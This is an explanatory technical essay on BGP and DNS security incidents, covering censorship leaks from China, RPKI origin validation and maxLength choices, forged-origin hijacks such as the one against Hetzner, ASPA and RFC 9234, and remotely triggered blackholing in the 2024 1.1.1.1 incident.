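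On 24 March 2010, engineers at the Chilean provider VTR asked NIC Chile, which runs the .cl domain, about strange DNS answers for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. NIC Chile's *Anomalous behavior of the DNS on March 24th, 2010* (2010) reports that its staff confirmed the problem at VTR and another provider, Telmex, and then found it on their own server in California. The queries were reaching the Beijing copy of the I-root server, which the Swedish organisation Netnod operates. Netnod withdrew the route the next day.

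VTR had noticed the false answers only a couple of days earlier, but the leak had started before then. CircleID's *Accidentally Importing Censorship* (2010), by Earl Zmijewski of Renesys, dates it to 3 March. A later Renesys presentation with the same title, by Madory, Popescu and Zmijewski (2010), shows that the Beijing server was visible abroad from January.

The leak went unnoticed for so long because a false answer required an unlikely combination of events. A user had to ask for a name that China blocked, at a time when the resolver had stored neither the answer for that name nor the list of .com servers, which it could keep for 48 hours. The resolver then had to choose the I-root from the 13 root servers, and its route to the I-root had to lead to Beijing. Once stored, however, a false answer could keep misdirecting users. Resolvers could store one false answer for Facebook, recorded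 during the incident, for a day.

The route leaked again on 3 June, partly through PCCW, the carrier that had spread Pakistan Telecom's false route in 2008. This time Madory and colleagues saw only correct answers abroad, while a user in China received both correct and false ones within the same hour. Netnod's chief executive, Kurt Erik Lindqvist, said the company had been assured that false answers could not reach foreign users again.

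In November 2021 a similar leak affected users in Mexico. The Meta engineer Bretelle (2021) reported in *K-root in CN leaking outside of CN*, a post to a mailing list for name-server operators, that a Mexican provider had told Meta its customers could not reach whatsapp.net. He used RIPE Atlas, RIPE NCC's network of volunteer-hosted measuring devices, and found that some Mexican queries to the K-root server were going through the carrier Transtelco and then China Telecom to the server's copy in Guangzhou. Those queries received false addresses, one of which belonged to Twitter.

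RIPE NCC, which operates the K-root, withdrew the route when it learned of the leak. Buddhdev (2021), of RIPE NCC, stressed on the same list that something between the server and its users had changed the answers, and that the server itself had not sent the false ones.

The leak had begun at least two months earlier and reached beyond Mexico. In *Intercept and Inject*, Nosyk, Lone and colleagues (2023) searched the records of about 13,000 RIPE Atlas devices and found 57, in 32 ASes and 15 countries, that had reached the Guangzhou server before Bretelle's report. Between February and October 2022, after the repair, 12 devices outside mainland China still reached it occasionally. Eleven did so over IPv6, the newer Internet addressing system, and received false answers for Facebook.

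### Do forged answers still cross borders?

Forged answers continued to spread after Sparks and colleagues' survey, but the later evidence doesn't measure how many foreign users they affect today. Citizen Lab's *GFWatch* (2021) found false records for about 77,000 censored domains in popular public resolvers, including Google's and Cloudflare's. People often switch to these resolvers to avoid their own provider's filters.

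*Wallbleed* (2025) examined a bug that made China's filters include parts of their memory in forged replies. In a scan of the IPv4 Internet, queries to 242 million addresses in 381 ASes triggered these replies, and some of the queries had both their source and destination outside China. China fixed the bug in March 2024, but the fix did not stop the filters from forging replies, so foreign queries that cross China's border are probably still at risk. Repeating the 2012 resolver survey would show how many are at risk.

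### How do these effects compare with leaked blocks?

| | Leaked block | Inherited transit filter | Forged name-server answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is affected abroad? | Users of the blocked service, on any network that sends traffic along the false route | Users whose traffic crosses the provider, for anything it blocks | Users of any resolver that accepts the forgery, for names the censor blocks |
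| How long does it last? | From about 45 minutes to more than a day in the known cases | As long as the filter and the path through it remain | Weeks or months in the root-server cases, usually with intermittent failures |
| How visible is it? | Route collectors can record the false origin | Tests from an affected network can reveal it | Users see occasional failures; comparing answers from several resolvers can reveal it |
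| Can the victim abroad fix it? | The service can announce competing routes, and networks can reject the false one | The network can change provider, if it has a choice | The site can sign its names, and the resolver's operator can check signatures |

A leaked false route can do much more damage in an hour than the 2010 root-server leak did, so people tend to notice it sooner. The root-server leak lasted at least three weeks because most lookups still worked and the failures looked like ordinary faults.

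Inherited filters can last for years. Route collectors can't detect them because they create no false origin, and the blocked website's operators may never notice that they have lost visitors in a small foreign market. Citizen Lab could identify the Indian filter because it returned a page that referred to an Indian government department. OONI's *Measuring Internet Censorship* reports that block pages have become less common as websites adopt encryption, and that governments increasingly interfere with encrypted connections instead. A user in Oman today might see only a failed connection, with no sign that India was responsible.

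An inherited filter also involves no false route, so the blocked website cannot respond as YouTube did in 2008, by announcing competing routes. Only networks on the user's side can change the path, and users usually cannot choose which transit their provider uses.

### Defences and their gaps

A network can avoid an inherited filter by buying transit from a company that does not filter. Sparks and colleagues also recommend that networks next to a censor prefer other paths, and that the organisations that run domain endings such as .de check their connections for filters. But a network chooses only its immediate provider, not every network further along the path. Ortwein and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that about 11% of paths to popular websites crossed Russia. Changing provider also helps little where every affordable route out of the country passes through the same neighbour.

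Users can instead send their traffic through a VPN, which hides the sites they visit from filters between them and the VPN's server. This fails if the filter blocks the VPN. Ordinary web encryption does not prevent blocking, because the filter can still cut the connection.

DNSSEC is the most direct defence against forged answers. The owner of a domain signs its records, and a resolver that checks signatures rejects the forgery and waits for the real reply. This works only if the owner signs and the resolver checks, and in the Mexican case neither did. When Bretelle wrote that signing would have helped, Andrews (2021), another participant in the discussion, asked why Facebook had not signed its own domains. DNSSEC cannot recover a real reply that a censor has discarded, or stop the censor from blocking the connection after a correct lookup.

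Encrypted lookups usually protect the link between the user and the resolver, but the forged answers in these cases entered between the resolver and the servers it consulted. A Mexican user with an encrypted connection to the provider's resolver would therefore still have received the false address. Nosyk and colleagues noted in 2023 that the standard for encrypting the link between resolvers and those servers was still unfinished. Switching to a resolver whose queries avoided China would have helped, but Citizen Lab found forged records in large public resolvers too.

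A resolver can also send each server only the part of the name that server needs. For example, it can ask a root server about .net without mentioning whatsapp.net. This would probably have prevented the false answers in Mexico, but it does not solve the larger problem that Sparks and colleagues found, because a resolver still has to ask the .de servers for epochtimes.de.

Root-server operators can try to stop their local routes from spreading abroad. The F-root's operator tags its routes in China "no-export" and tells its hosts that the routes must not leave the country, according to Ray Bellis, whom Bretelle quoted on the mailing list. An F-root route from Beijing nevertheless leaked in 2011, though nobody reported forged answers. RIPE NCC now labels the route from each K-root site to detect leaks sooner, but these labels don't protect queries that cross China on their way to other servers.

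The censoring network could prevent the harm abroad by filtering only its own country's users and not traffic that passes through from elsewhere. This may be technically possible, since foreign users received correct answers from Beijing in June 2010. Sparks and colleagues could not tell whether there were technical obstacles, because China does not disclose how its filters work.

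## Would today's route checks stop the 2008 hijack?

Today's route checks would probably stop the hijack if YouTube had signed its prefix and PCCW checked its customers' announcements. Before using a customer's route, a transit provider can compare the prefix with a list of those the customer may announce, as it could in 2008. It can now also check whether the route conflicts with a ROA. This second check wasn't available at the time of the hijack. When RIPE NCC published its study of the incident, its members were still discussing whether to introduce digital certificates for addresses.

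### Lists of permitted prefixes

A routing registry is a public database in which operators record the routes they intend to announce. An entry called a route object pairs a prefix with the AS that will originate it. Another, called an AS-SET, lists the ASes whose routes a network will pass on, usually its own and its customers'. To build a filter for a customer, a provider looks up the customer's AS-SET, collects the route objects of every AS in it, and loads those prefixes into its routers. The routers then reject any other prefix the customer announces.

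PCCW could have checked Pakistan Telecom's announcements against a routing registry in February 2008. RIPE NCC noted in its study that operators could stop such false announcements from spreading by configuring their routers properly, and that it ran a registry to help them. Pakistan Telecom had no reason to register YouTube's prefix, so a filter at PCCW built from Pakistan Telecom's registry entries should have dropped the false /24.

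But these lists can be far too broad, because an AS-SET can contain other AS-SETs. In the talk *False immunity*, Cloudflare engineer Herdes describes a hijack of 1.1.1.1/32 that reached the American carrier Lumen through Telecom Egypt. For prefixes that long, Lumen apparently checked only registry entries. Cloudflare's AS number was nested several levels down in Telecom Egypt's AS-SET, so the filter treated Cloudflare's addresses as ones Telecom Egypt could legitimately pass on. If Pakistan Telecom's AS-SET had included YouTube's through similar nesting, PCCW's filter would have let the false route through.

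The lists also work best close to the source of a route. Bhatia notes that it is very hard to filter routes from a large network with many customers of its own, or from one several steps away. Once PCCW had accepted the false route in 2008, the carriers that peered with it had no short list to check the route against.

### The rule for checking an origin

Any network can apply route origin validation (ROV) to any route, because ROV doesn't require knowing who buys transit from whom. The regional address registries issue certificates to the holders of address blocks, and a holder uses its certificate to sign a route origin authorization (ROA). Each validating network regularly downloads the signed records, verifies the signatures, and gives its routers a plain list of the results. Each entry has a prefix, a maxLength and an AS number. If the holder left maxLength blank, it equals the length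 of the prefix.

Mohapatra, Scudder and colleagues (2013), in *BGP Prefix Origin Validation*, set out the rule that routers apply. It rests on two definitions:

- An entry **covers** a route if the route's prefix is the same as the entry's prefix or lies inside it.
- An entry **matches** a route if it covers the route, the route's prefix is no longer than maxLength, and the route's origin is the AS in the entry.

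The router then gives the route one of three states:

- **Valid:** at least one entry matches the route.
- **Invalid:** at least one entry covers the route, but none matches it.
- **Not found:** no entry covers the route.

A route is valid if it matches any one ROA, so a holder can authorise several networks to announce the same prefix by signing a ROA for each. Under the standard, a router may not exclude a route for being invalid unless its operator has configured it to do so.

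Networks that validate routes reject invalid ones but accept those in the "not found" state, because a large part of the Internet has no ROAs. A ROA therefore protects only the holder who signs it. Job Snijders, an engineer who helped write several of the standards, expects networks to keep accepting "not found" routes even if nearly everyone signs. In a comment on APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026), he points out that if a registry's mistake made all the ROAs disappear, networks that refused these routes could no longer reach anything.

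### Applying the rule to the 2008 routes

Suppose YouTube had signed a ROA allowing its AS36561 to originate 208.65.152.0/22. The outcome for each route announced that evening would depend on the maxLength YouTube chose.

| Route | Origin | No ROA | maxLength 22 | maxLength 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208.65.152.0/22 | YouTube | Not found | Valid | Valid |
| 208.65.153.0/24 | Pakistan Telecom | Not found | Invalid | Invalid |
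| 208.65.153.0/24 | YouTube | Not found | Invalid | Valid |
| 208.65.153.0/25 and 208.65.153.128/25 | YouTube | Not found | Invalid | Invalid |

Pakistan Telecom's /24 is inside YouTube's /22, so the ROA covers it. With a maxLength of 22, the false route is invalid because its prefix is too long and its origin is wrong. With a maxLength of 24, the length is acceptable but the origin is still wrong. In either case, PCCW and every network that received the route from PCCW would have had grounds to reject it.

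The maxLength matters more for YouTube's response. With a maxLength of 22, the /24 that YouTube announced at 20:07 to win back its traffic would have been invalid, and validating networks would have discarded it along with the false one. A maxLength of 24 would have made YouTube's /24 valid. YouTube's /25s would have been invalid under either ROA, but most networks rejected them anyway because of their length.

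Pakistan Telecom could also have caught the mistake itself. Mohapatra and colleagues recommend that routers validate routes that enter BGP from other sources, including those that engineers type in by hand. Manual entry is one likely origin of the false /24. The company's border routers could then have refused to export the invalid route while its other routers kept using it to block YouTube in Pakistan.

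### How many prefixes have a ROA?

About two-thirds of the prefixes in the global routing table now have a valid ROA. In March, APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reported that 60.3% of routes worldwide were valid, 37.7% were not found and 2.0% were invalid. On 20 June, APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026), which counts the routes visible from a point in Japan, found valid ROAs for 705,032 of 1,058,575 IPv4 prefixes, or 67%. Another 352,242 had no ROA.

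Much of the recent growth came from China. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that the share of Chinese routes with a ROA rose from 4% in April to 81% in July, after the national registry published tens of thousands of ROAs for the country's large carriers. Coverage remains uneven elsewhere. North Korea has signed all four of its IPv4 routes, while South Korea has signed almost none.

A Pakistani operator that leaked a block today would be announcing the blocked service's prefix, so the check would depend on that service's ROA, and Pakistan's own ROA coverage would make no difference. If the service had no ROA, it would be in much the same position as YouTube in 2008, because every router would classify the false route as "not found" and accept it. Iraq's false /20 for Telegram spread worldwide in 2023 partly for this reason.

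### Which carriers reject invalid routes?

Two recent tests examined the large carriers individually. Herdes announced routes that covered single addresses and conflicted with ROAs, sending them to 15 carriers one at a time, then checked whether traffic from inside each carrier's network could reach those addresses. Thirteen carriers rejected the routes. Zayo accepted them, and Lumen accepted the IPv4 ones, because both apparently exempt very long prefixes from the check.

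In *TORCH*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based their measurements on invalid routes that other networks were already announcing. In December 2025 they sent test packets through about 5,300 relays around the world towards an average of 216 IPv6 prefixes a day, and traced whether the packets reached a network that was not authorised to announce the prefix. They scored each AS by the share of these prefixes for which its traffic could not reach an unauthorised network.

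| Carrier | Did it reject Herdes's test routes? | Score in Tian and colleagues' IPv6 test |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Yes | 98.7% |
| Verizon | Yes | 98.7% |
| Orange | Yes | 96.4% |
| Zayo | No | 92.4% |
| NTT | Yes | 90.8% |
| Cogent | Yes | 73.6% |
| Tata Communications | Yes | 71.4% |
| PCCW | Yes | 69.6% |
| Hurricane Electric | Yes | 52.4% |
| Arelion | Yes | 50.0% |
| Lumen | IPv6 only | 40.2% |

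The tests disagree about several carriers, including PCCW, possibly because their methods differed. Herdes's routes all came from Cloudflare, which has one kind of business relationship with each carrier, while the routes in the IPv6 test came from many networks and entered the carriers at many points. A carrier that rejects an invalid route from Cloudflare may accept one from a paying customer, an exception that Tian and colleagues mention. Their score also counts traffic that another network diverted after the carrier had handed it over, so a carrier can score low without having accepted the false routes itself.

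PCCW would probably reject Pakistan Telecom's route today, but these results leave real doubt. Pakistan Telecom was a customer, and exceptions are most likely for customers. Tian and colleagues also cite APNIC's IPv4 measurements, which showed low or unstable filtering at PCCW. Other IPv4 estimates vary widely. One research group found strong protection at 16 of the 17 largest carriers, while another found clear evidence of filtering at only 9 of 15.

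Smaller networks vary even more. Of the 1,685 ASes that Tian and colleagues could assess, 26.9% scored above 90% and 30.4% below 50%. These scores include protection provided by other networks, so a small network that checks nothing can still score well if its providers filter for it.

Kentik finds that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the Internet. In 2008 the false route reached 97 of the 170 networks that Renesys observed, or 57%. If YouTube had signed its prefix and PCCW had still accepted the false route, the route would probably have spread to far fewer networks under today's checks, although the two figures come from different sets of observers.

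In the IPv6 test, more than 84% of the ASes measured could reach an invalid prefix that Cloudflare deliberately announces so that people can test their providers. This seems to contradict Kentik's finding, but Cloudflare announces the prefix from hundreds of places, so it can enter through any network that does not check routes. A block that leaks from a single national operator can spread through far fewer connections.

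### How can a network that rejects the route still lose traffic?

A network can reject a false route and still lose traffic to it, because the next network on the path selects its route independently. In the earlier six-network example, Alder buys transit from North, and Telecom announces a false /24 inside Site's /22. Suppose Alder validates routes and North does not. Alder discards the false /24 and sends its packets to North along the true /22. North does its own lookup, finds the /24 and sends the packets to Telecom.

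Tian and colleagues found two networks in Alder's position. There was strong evidence that both rejected invalid routes, but their providers accepted an invalid /44 inside a valid /32. Packets the researchers sent to an address in the /44 went to the invalid origin, while packets to other addresses in the /32 reached the right network.

A single large carrier can cause the same problem much more widely, even when the competing routes have the same length. Tata Communications held both a valid and an invalid route to one IPv6 /48, and most of the traffic that crossed Tata followed the invalid one through the Indian carrier Airtel. The researchers could trace traffic from 15 other top-ranked carriers, and all 15 lost traffic to the invalid route, although 14 appeared to hold only the valid one. At least 845 networks downstream of these carriers were affected. Nobody was harmed, because the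 same organisation probably ran both origins, but a real hijack could have exploited the same gap.

A single unfiltered upstream can also let a false route reach some networks abroad, as India's leak in June 2026 showed. Telegram had signed its prefixes, but Rcom's only transit provider, FLAG, did not check the routes.

### Why do networks still accept invalid routes?

Most invalid routes are honest mistakes, so a carrier that rejects them sometimes cuts off legitimate users. CableLabs' *Exploring the Hidden Causes and Security Risks of RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* (2026) summarises a study of routing data from January 2023 to July 2024, which found more than 6,000 invalid prefixes on any given day. That number barely fell as more networks signed their routes.

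Leasing causes many of these errors. A company that rents out addresses usually keeps control of the ROAs for them, and if it forgets to authorise the tenant, the tenant's routes are invalid. Other errors occur when companies that protect networks from attack announce customers' prefixes under their own AS numbers, but the ROA names only the customer.

The researchers used more than 5,000 RIPE Atlas devices to measure the harm. For 3.1% of the invalid prefixes, at least one device's network lost the connection. For another 18.5%, traffic took an unintended path, sometimes bypassing the company that was supposed to screen it for attacks. This harm falls on the carrier's customers and the people trying to reach them, while stopping a hijack mostly benefits other people. In 2008, Huston made a similar point about customer filters.

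An address holder can also harm itself with a faulty ROA. According to Kentik, a mistake during the introduction of North Korea's ROA took the whole country off the Internet.

### A forged origin can pass

ROV compares only the last AS in the path with the ROA, and BGP cannot prove that this AS really announced the route. A hijacker can therefore put the true holder's AS number at the end of the path and its own in front, as if it were the holder's neighbour. Mohapatra and colleagues acknowledged this in the standard, where they described the check more as protection against misconfiguration than as true security.

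An attacker used this method in August 2026 against Hetzner, a large German hosting company. Hetzner announced 162.55.0.0/16 and had a ROA for it with a maxLength of 24. *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* (Madory, 2026) reports that on 28 August a route to 162.55.80.0/24 appeared with a path ending in 62390 24940, where AS24940 is Hetzner. The route probably came from AS62390, the hosting company NexonHost, either through a break-in or through a customer who exploited gaps in its security. Because the origin and length both matched the ROA, every validating router classified the route as valid.

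The addresses included a server that distributed software updates, and the attacker used the diverted traffic to send a malicious update to a small number of machines. Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026), the victim's own account, reports about 33 hours between the first false route and the last, with a long break in the middle. At its peak, the route reached about 72% of the 368 networks that feed RIPE NCC's collectors. That is more than twice the share Kentik says invalid routes usually reach, which gives a rough idea of how much the forged origin helped.

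A tighter ROA, with a maxLength of 16, would have made the false /24 invalid, and Madory believes far fewer networks would have carried it. On the RIPE routing working group's mailing list, Antonis (2026) bet that the hijack would not have happened. That may be too optimistic, because the attacker could still have forged a route to the whole /16. But that route would have competed with Hetzner's own /16, whose path was one network shorter.

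In July 2025, according to APNIC, another attacker used forged documents and a lookalike domain name to pose as a small Indonesian provider, and persuaded a multinational carrier to sell it transit. The attacker then announced part of the address space of LACNIC, the registry for Latin America, in three bursts of 5 to 20 minutes, using false origins that route origin validation did not mark invalid. Broad maxLength values made the attack easier, but the carrier's main failure was not verifying its customer's identity.

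Leaked blocks have so far been easier to detect than these attacks. Pakistan Telecom, Campana, RTComm and Rcom all named themselves as the origin, which is what happens when an engineer just enters a null route. If Pakistan Telecom had put YouTube's AS number at the end of the path, a ROA with a maxLength of 24 would have made its /24 valid. APNIC's *Beyond origin validation* (2026) argues that as origin checks make ordinary hijacks less rewarding, attackers gain relatively more from methods that nobody checks for.

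### Tight ROAs or fast rescues?

A tight ROA protects a prefix against forged origins, but it can also prevent the holder from announcing a smaller block in an emergency. In the Hetzner case, a maxLength of 24 let the attacker's /24 pass, but it also let Hetzner respond with a valid /24 of its own. Ten minutes before Hetzner's /24 took effect, 211 of the collectors' peers were sending traffic to the attacker. Virtualizor counted 13 at its next check and none ten minutes later. Hetzner withdrew its /24 that afternoon, the attacker returned within six hours, and Hetzner had to announce the /24 again the next morning.

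Hetzner's /24 recovered far more of its traffic than YouTube's did in 2008. The forged origin probably helped, because it lengthened the attacker's path by one network. The false route also appeared and disappeared thousands of times, which led some carriers to suppress it.

In *The Use of maxLength in the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)*, Gilad, Goldberg and colleagues (2022) recommend tight ROAs, which authorise only the prefixes a network actually announces. They cite June 2017 measurements in which 12% of the prefixes in ROAs had a maxLength longer than the prefix itself. For 84% of these, the ROA also authorised smaller blocks that the holder did not announce, which left those blocks open to the kind of attack that Hetzner suffered.

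A holder with a tight ROA could in theory sign a new one when a hijack begins. But new RPKI records reach other networks much more slowly than BGP announcements do, so Gilad and colleagues advise operators not to rely on new ROAs for urgent changes. YouTube took 80 minutes to announce its /24, and would then have had to wait for validating networks to download the new ROA.

Without a new ROA, the holder's rescue route is invalid. It can still help at networks that don't validate, which are the ones that accepted the hijacker's route, unless every path from the holder to those networks crosses one that rejects invalid routes. Gilad and colleagues still prefer tight ROAs, because tight ROAs prevent more of the damage at the start and because the areas that a rescue route can't reach should shrink as more networks validate. They also suggest that holders connect directly to networks that would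 otherwise not receive the route.

YouTube could have avoided much of this dilemma by always announcing its four /24s and signing ROAs for exactly those prefixes and the /22. The table compares this with the two simpler ROAs.

| What YouTube announces and signs | False /24 that names Pakistan Telecom | False /24 that names YouTube | YouTube's own /24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the /22, with maxLength 22 | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid if announced in an emergency |
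| Only the /22, with maxLength 24 | Invalid | Valid, with no competition until YouTube responds | Valid if announced in an emergency |
| The /22 and all four /24s, each signed exactly | Invalid | Valid, but competes with YouTube's shorter path from the start | Valid and already in place |

The last option best protects a busy service with few prefixes, but routing tables would grow far too large if everyone used it. A holder that will not announce its /24s should usually choose the tight ROA, because it defends against both accidental and forged /24s. Countering a false route also matters less if most networks have already rejected it.

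McPherson and Ulevitch had much the same argument in 2008 about how strict customer filters should be. Registries have since made the strict setting easier to choose. In the thread Antonis contributed to, Tim Bruijnzeels of RIPE NCC explained that the registry's form for creating ROAs sets maxLength to the prefix length by default. Everywan (2026), a networking company that examined the history of Hetzner's ROA, reported that it had allowed /24s since at least March 2021. The ROA's maxLength changed to 16 on 2 September, a few days after the attack.

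### Leaks that keep the true origin

ROV also cannot stop a route leak in which the origin is genuine and the fault is elsewhere in the path. Cloudflare's *ASPA* (2026) compares a normal path to a mountain. The route climbs from a customer through one or more providers, may cross one link between peers at the top, and then descends from providers to customers. In a typical leak, the route descends to a customer and then climbs again.

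Cloudflare leaked routes on 22 January 2026. An error in an automated change to its routing policy made a router in Miami announce IPv6 routes that it should have kept from other networks. For 25 minutes, traffic between outside networks flowed into Cloudflare's Miami data centre. The extra traffic overloaded the company's links, and firewalls discarded some of it because it was not meant for Cloudflare or its customers.

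The leak that Airtel accepted on 28 May reached further, affecting the prefixes of 1,005 networks in 75 countries. In that leak, the American company Zenlayer passed on Tata's routes. Bhatia lists several smaller leaks between Tata and Airtel that were still happening when he wrote. In each, a smaller Indian network had learned routes from one of the two carriers and announced them to the other.

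Operators can already prevent many such leaks with peer lock, in which two large networks agree to exchange routes only over their direct connections. Each then rejects any path containing the other's AS number if it arrives from somewhere else. Bhatia estimates that a simple version, in which India's main carriers refused to accept one another's routes from their customers, would stop 90% of these leaks. But peer lock requires an arrangement for each pair of networks, and he doubts that Airtel, Jio and Tata could apply it fully, because some of their traffic to one another seems always to take indirect paths.

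### What would ASPA and RFC 9234 add?

Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) extends RPKI checks from a route's origin to its path. The holder of an AS number signs a list of its transit providers. For any two neighbouring ASes in a path, a router can then check whether the first has authorised the second as its provider. The check has three possible results: the second AS is on the list, it is not on the list, or the first AS has published no list (Bruijnzeels, 2026, *ASPA*).

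In the May leak, Airtel received a route that had passed from Tata to Zenlayer. When a network receives a route from a customer or peer, every earlier step should have been from customer to provider. Tata does not buy transit from Zenlayer, so a signed list of Tata's providers would have omitted Zenlayer, and Airtel could have rejected the route as invalid. If Tata had published no list, the check would have been inconclusive, and Airtel would have had no reason to reject the route.

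ASPA could also have exposed the forged route to Hetzner's addresses. The path showed Hetzner handing its route to NexonHost, but an ASPA record listing Hetzner's providers would not have included NexonHost. Most networks that checked the record could then have rejected the route. Cloudflare notes that a provider can still invent a link to another network in the paths it sends to its own customers, because ASPA records don't list peers.

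RFC 9234, a 2022 IETF standard, marks routes to stop customers from passing them from one provider to another. The two networks on each connection first configure their roles, such as customer and provider. When a provider sends a route to a customer, it attaches a mark called Only to Customer. If the customer then announces the route to another provider, that provider can recognise the leak and reject it. In the May case, Tata would have attached the mark and Airtel would have detected it, even if Zenlayer had done nothing.

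Neither measure would have stopped the 2008 hijack. Pakistan Telecom announced the false route as its origin and sent it to PCCW, its real provider, and both measures are designed to accept a path from a customer to its provider. ASPA would have helped only if Pakistan Telecom had forged YouTube's AS number as the origin.

ASPA and RFC 9234 could both be very effective against route leaks if most networks used them. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026) cites estimates by the engineer Antonio Prado that ASPA could cut the number of networks affected by leaks by up to 96%, and that RFC 9234 could suppress more than 98% of leaks that travel through several networks.

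Neither is close to that level of use. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) counted ASPA records for 87 ASes at the end of 2024 and 556 a year later. By 26 July 2026 the total had reached 2,229, or 2.5% of ASes, according to Hurricane Electric figures reported by Ipregistry. Other networks also have to check the records. Several open-source routing programs can do so, but makers of commercial routers were still developing support at the start of 2026. The specification, *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects* (Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues, 2026), had the working group's agreement in August but was not yet a standard.

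RFC 9234 has been a standard for four years, but it too is still in early adoption. Cloudflare advises operators to ask their suppliers whether their routers support it.

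## What happens when a network asks its neighbours to discard traffic?

When attackers flood a computer with more traffic than its network's connection can carry, everything else behind that connection slows down or fails too. To keep the rest working, the network can ask its provider to discard all traffic addressed to the computer under attack. It makes this request by announcing a specially tagged BGP route to that one address, a practice called remotely triggered blackholing (RTBH). Most large providers exempt these requests from route origin validation, so a false request can cut off a service even if its owner has signed its routes.

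### One address, one announcement

Bhatia gives the example of a network with a 100-gigabit link that suffers a 400-gigabit attack. The network's own routers can't help, because the traffic fills the link before reaching them. The provider has to drop the traffic before it enters the link. The network therefore announces a /32 route to the attacked address and attaches a community, the same kind of tag as "no-export". The provider's routers recognise the tag and discard traffic to that address. The attackers still take that address offline, but the network's other addresses recover.

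Providers once used different signals for discard requests, such as private tags or separate BGP sessions, and customers had to learn each one. *BLACKHOLE Community* (King, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016) defined a common tag for the IETF, 65535:666. Each operator decides whether to honour it, and two neighbouring networks must agree to use it before either sends a request. Routers should not discard traffic because of the tag unless their operator has configured them to.

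A blackhole request is the most direct way to use routing against a single hostile address, such as that of a server directing an attack. It takes effect once one provider accepts it and discards traffic to the address from all its customers, whereas a false route like Pakistan Telecom's has to spread from network to network and be chosen over the true route at each one. Providers that refuse ordinary routes longer than /24 often accept a blackhole route for a single address (a /32), so neighbouring addresses stay online. The requesting network can end the block by withdrawing the route.

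The provider discards only traffic going to the address. A hostile server could still send packets, but it would receive no replies through that provider. Networks that reach the server by other paths would be unaffected, and the server's operator could move it to a new address.

A BGP extension called Flowspec also lets networks send more selective instructions, to filter or slow down one kind of traffic. In a discussion on the NANOG list in July 2026, Saku Ytti said operators were right to distrust Flowspec rules from outside their own networks, because of bugs and design mistakes. Phil Bedard noted in the same discussion that complex rules take up more of a router's expensive specialised memory. Herdes (2026), in *RTBH Support Across the Industry*, accepted that blackhole requests will remain in use, because many small and medium-sized networks find them useful.

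### Who may ask?

The rules set out by King and colleagues allow a provider to honour a neighbour's request only if the neighbour has the authority to announce the address or a larger block that contains it, and the provider has agreed to accept requests over that connection. BKNIX's *Blackholing*, a page of instructions for members of a Thai Internet exchange, similarly limits requests to single addresses within a member's own space.

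Only the network responsible for an address therefore has the right to ask others to discard traffic to it, even if someone is using the address to do harm. The victim of an attack can ask its provider to drop traffic to the victim's own address, but has no right to ask the same for the attacker's address. The attacker's network could make that request. Any other provider could null-route the attacker's address within its own network, without sending a request to anyone.

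A provider that accepts a request should add a no-export or no-advertise tag to keep the route inside its network. King and colleagues urge extreme caution about passing such routes on, because a leaked more-specific route can disrupt other networks.

BGP also provides no way to verify who attached a tag. A network along the path can add the blackhole tag to someone else's route, which turns a normal announcement into a request to discard traffic. BGPsec, which signs each step of an AS path, does not protect the tags either.

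### A false request for 1.1.1.1

On 27 June 2024, the Brazilian operator Eletronet hijacked Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 by announcing the /32 to its peers, providers and customers. Herdes and colleagues report that one unnamed top-tier carrier treated the route as a blackhole request and discarded its customers' traffic to the address. Nova Rede began leaking Cloudflare's genuine /24 a minute after the hijack.

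| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:51 | Eletronet begins announcing 1.1.1.1/32 |
| 18:52 | The top-tier carrier accepts the /32 as a blackhole request |
| 18:52 | Nova Rede leaks 1.1.1.0/24 to the provider Peer 1, which spreads it through Internet exchanges |
| 20:03 | Cloudflare raises an internal incident |
| 20:08 | Cloudflare shuts one connection to Eletronet and contacts the company |
| 20:10 | Nova Rede leaks the /24 over a different path, which delivers traffic to Cloudflare slowly |
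| 20:17 | Cloudflare contacts Nova Rede |
| 21:56 | Cloudflare shuts a second connection to Eletronet |
| 22:16 | Nova Rede leaks the /24 again, but the hijack and the discarding of traffic appear to be over |
| 02:28 on 28 June | Nova Rede ends the leak |

The damage reached over 300 networks in 70 countries. Herdes and colleagues attribute much of it to one carrier, because any network that relied on that carrier to reach 1.1.1.1 was cut off.

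The leak spread the harm by drawing more traffic to Eletronet, which connected directly to Cloudflare and had passed the /24 to its customer Nova Rede. Requests from Germany and the United States, which would normally never go to Brazil, followed the leaked route to Eletronet. Many failed because Eletronet was discarding traffic for 1.1.1.1 somewhere in its network. Others got through slowly, probably when the false /32 briefly disappeared.

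Eletronet probably made a mistake. APNIC's *When routing breaks your (open) DNS service* (2024) explains that people had long used this block of addresses in documentation, sample configurations and free Wi-Fi systems. Cloudflare still encounters networks that use 1.1.1.1 for their own purposes, and such a network can easily announce it by accident.

Cloudflare had signed its /24 with a maxLength of 24, so the false /32 was invalid because of both its origin and its length. Cloudflare's own routers rejected it, but the company could not make the carrier do the same. YouTube had responded to the 2008 hijack by announcing more-specific routes, but Cloudflare had none to announce because a /32 is already a single address. Shutting the connections to Eletronet could limit the effects of the leak, but it could not restore traffic that the carrier was discarding.

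Cloudflare took 72 minutes to raise an incident, almost as long as the 80 minutes YouTube took to announce its first countermeasure. The false /32 had appeared in RouteViews' public records by 18:53, so an automated search for unexpected routes to 1.1.1.1 could have found it over an hour earlier. Cloudflare has since added data sources to its leak detection and begun work on using real-time data. The low share of affected users may have contributed to the delay. APNIC thought the incident might have affected millions of people, but probably only a small share of the Internet's users.

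### Why do requests escape origin checks?

Route origin validation would often reject genuine blackhole requests along with false ones. If Cloudflare itself asked a provider to discard traffic to 1.1.1.1, the /32 it announced would be longer than its ROA allows and therefore invalid. King and colleagues require operators to ensure that origin checks do not block legitimate requests.

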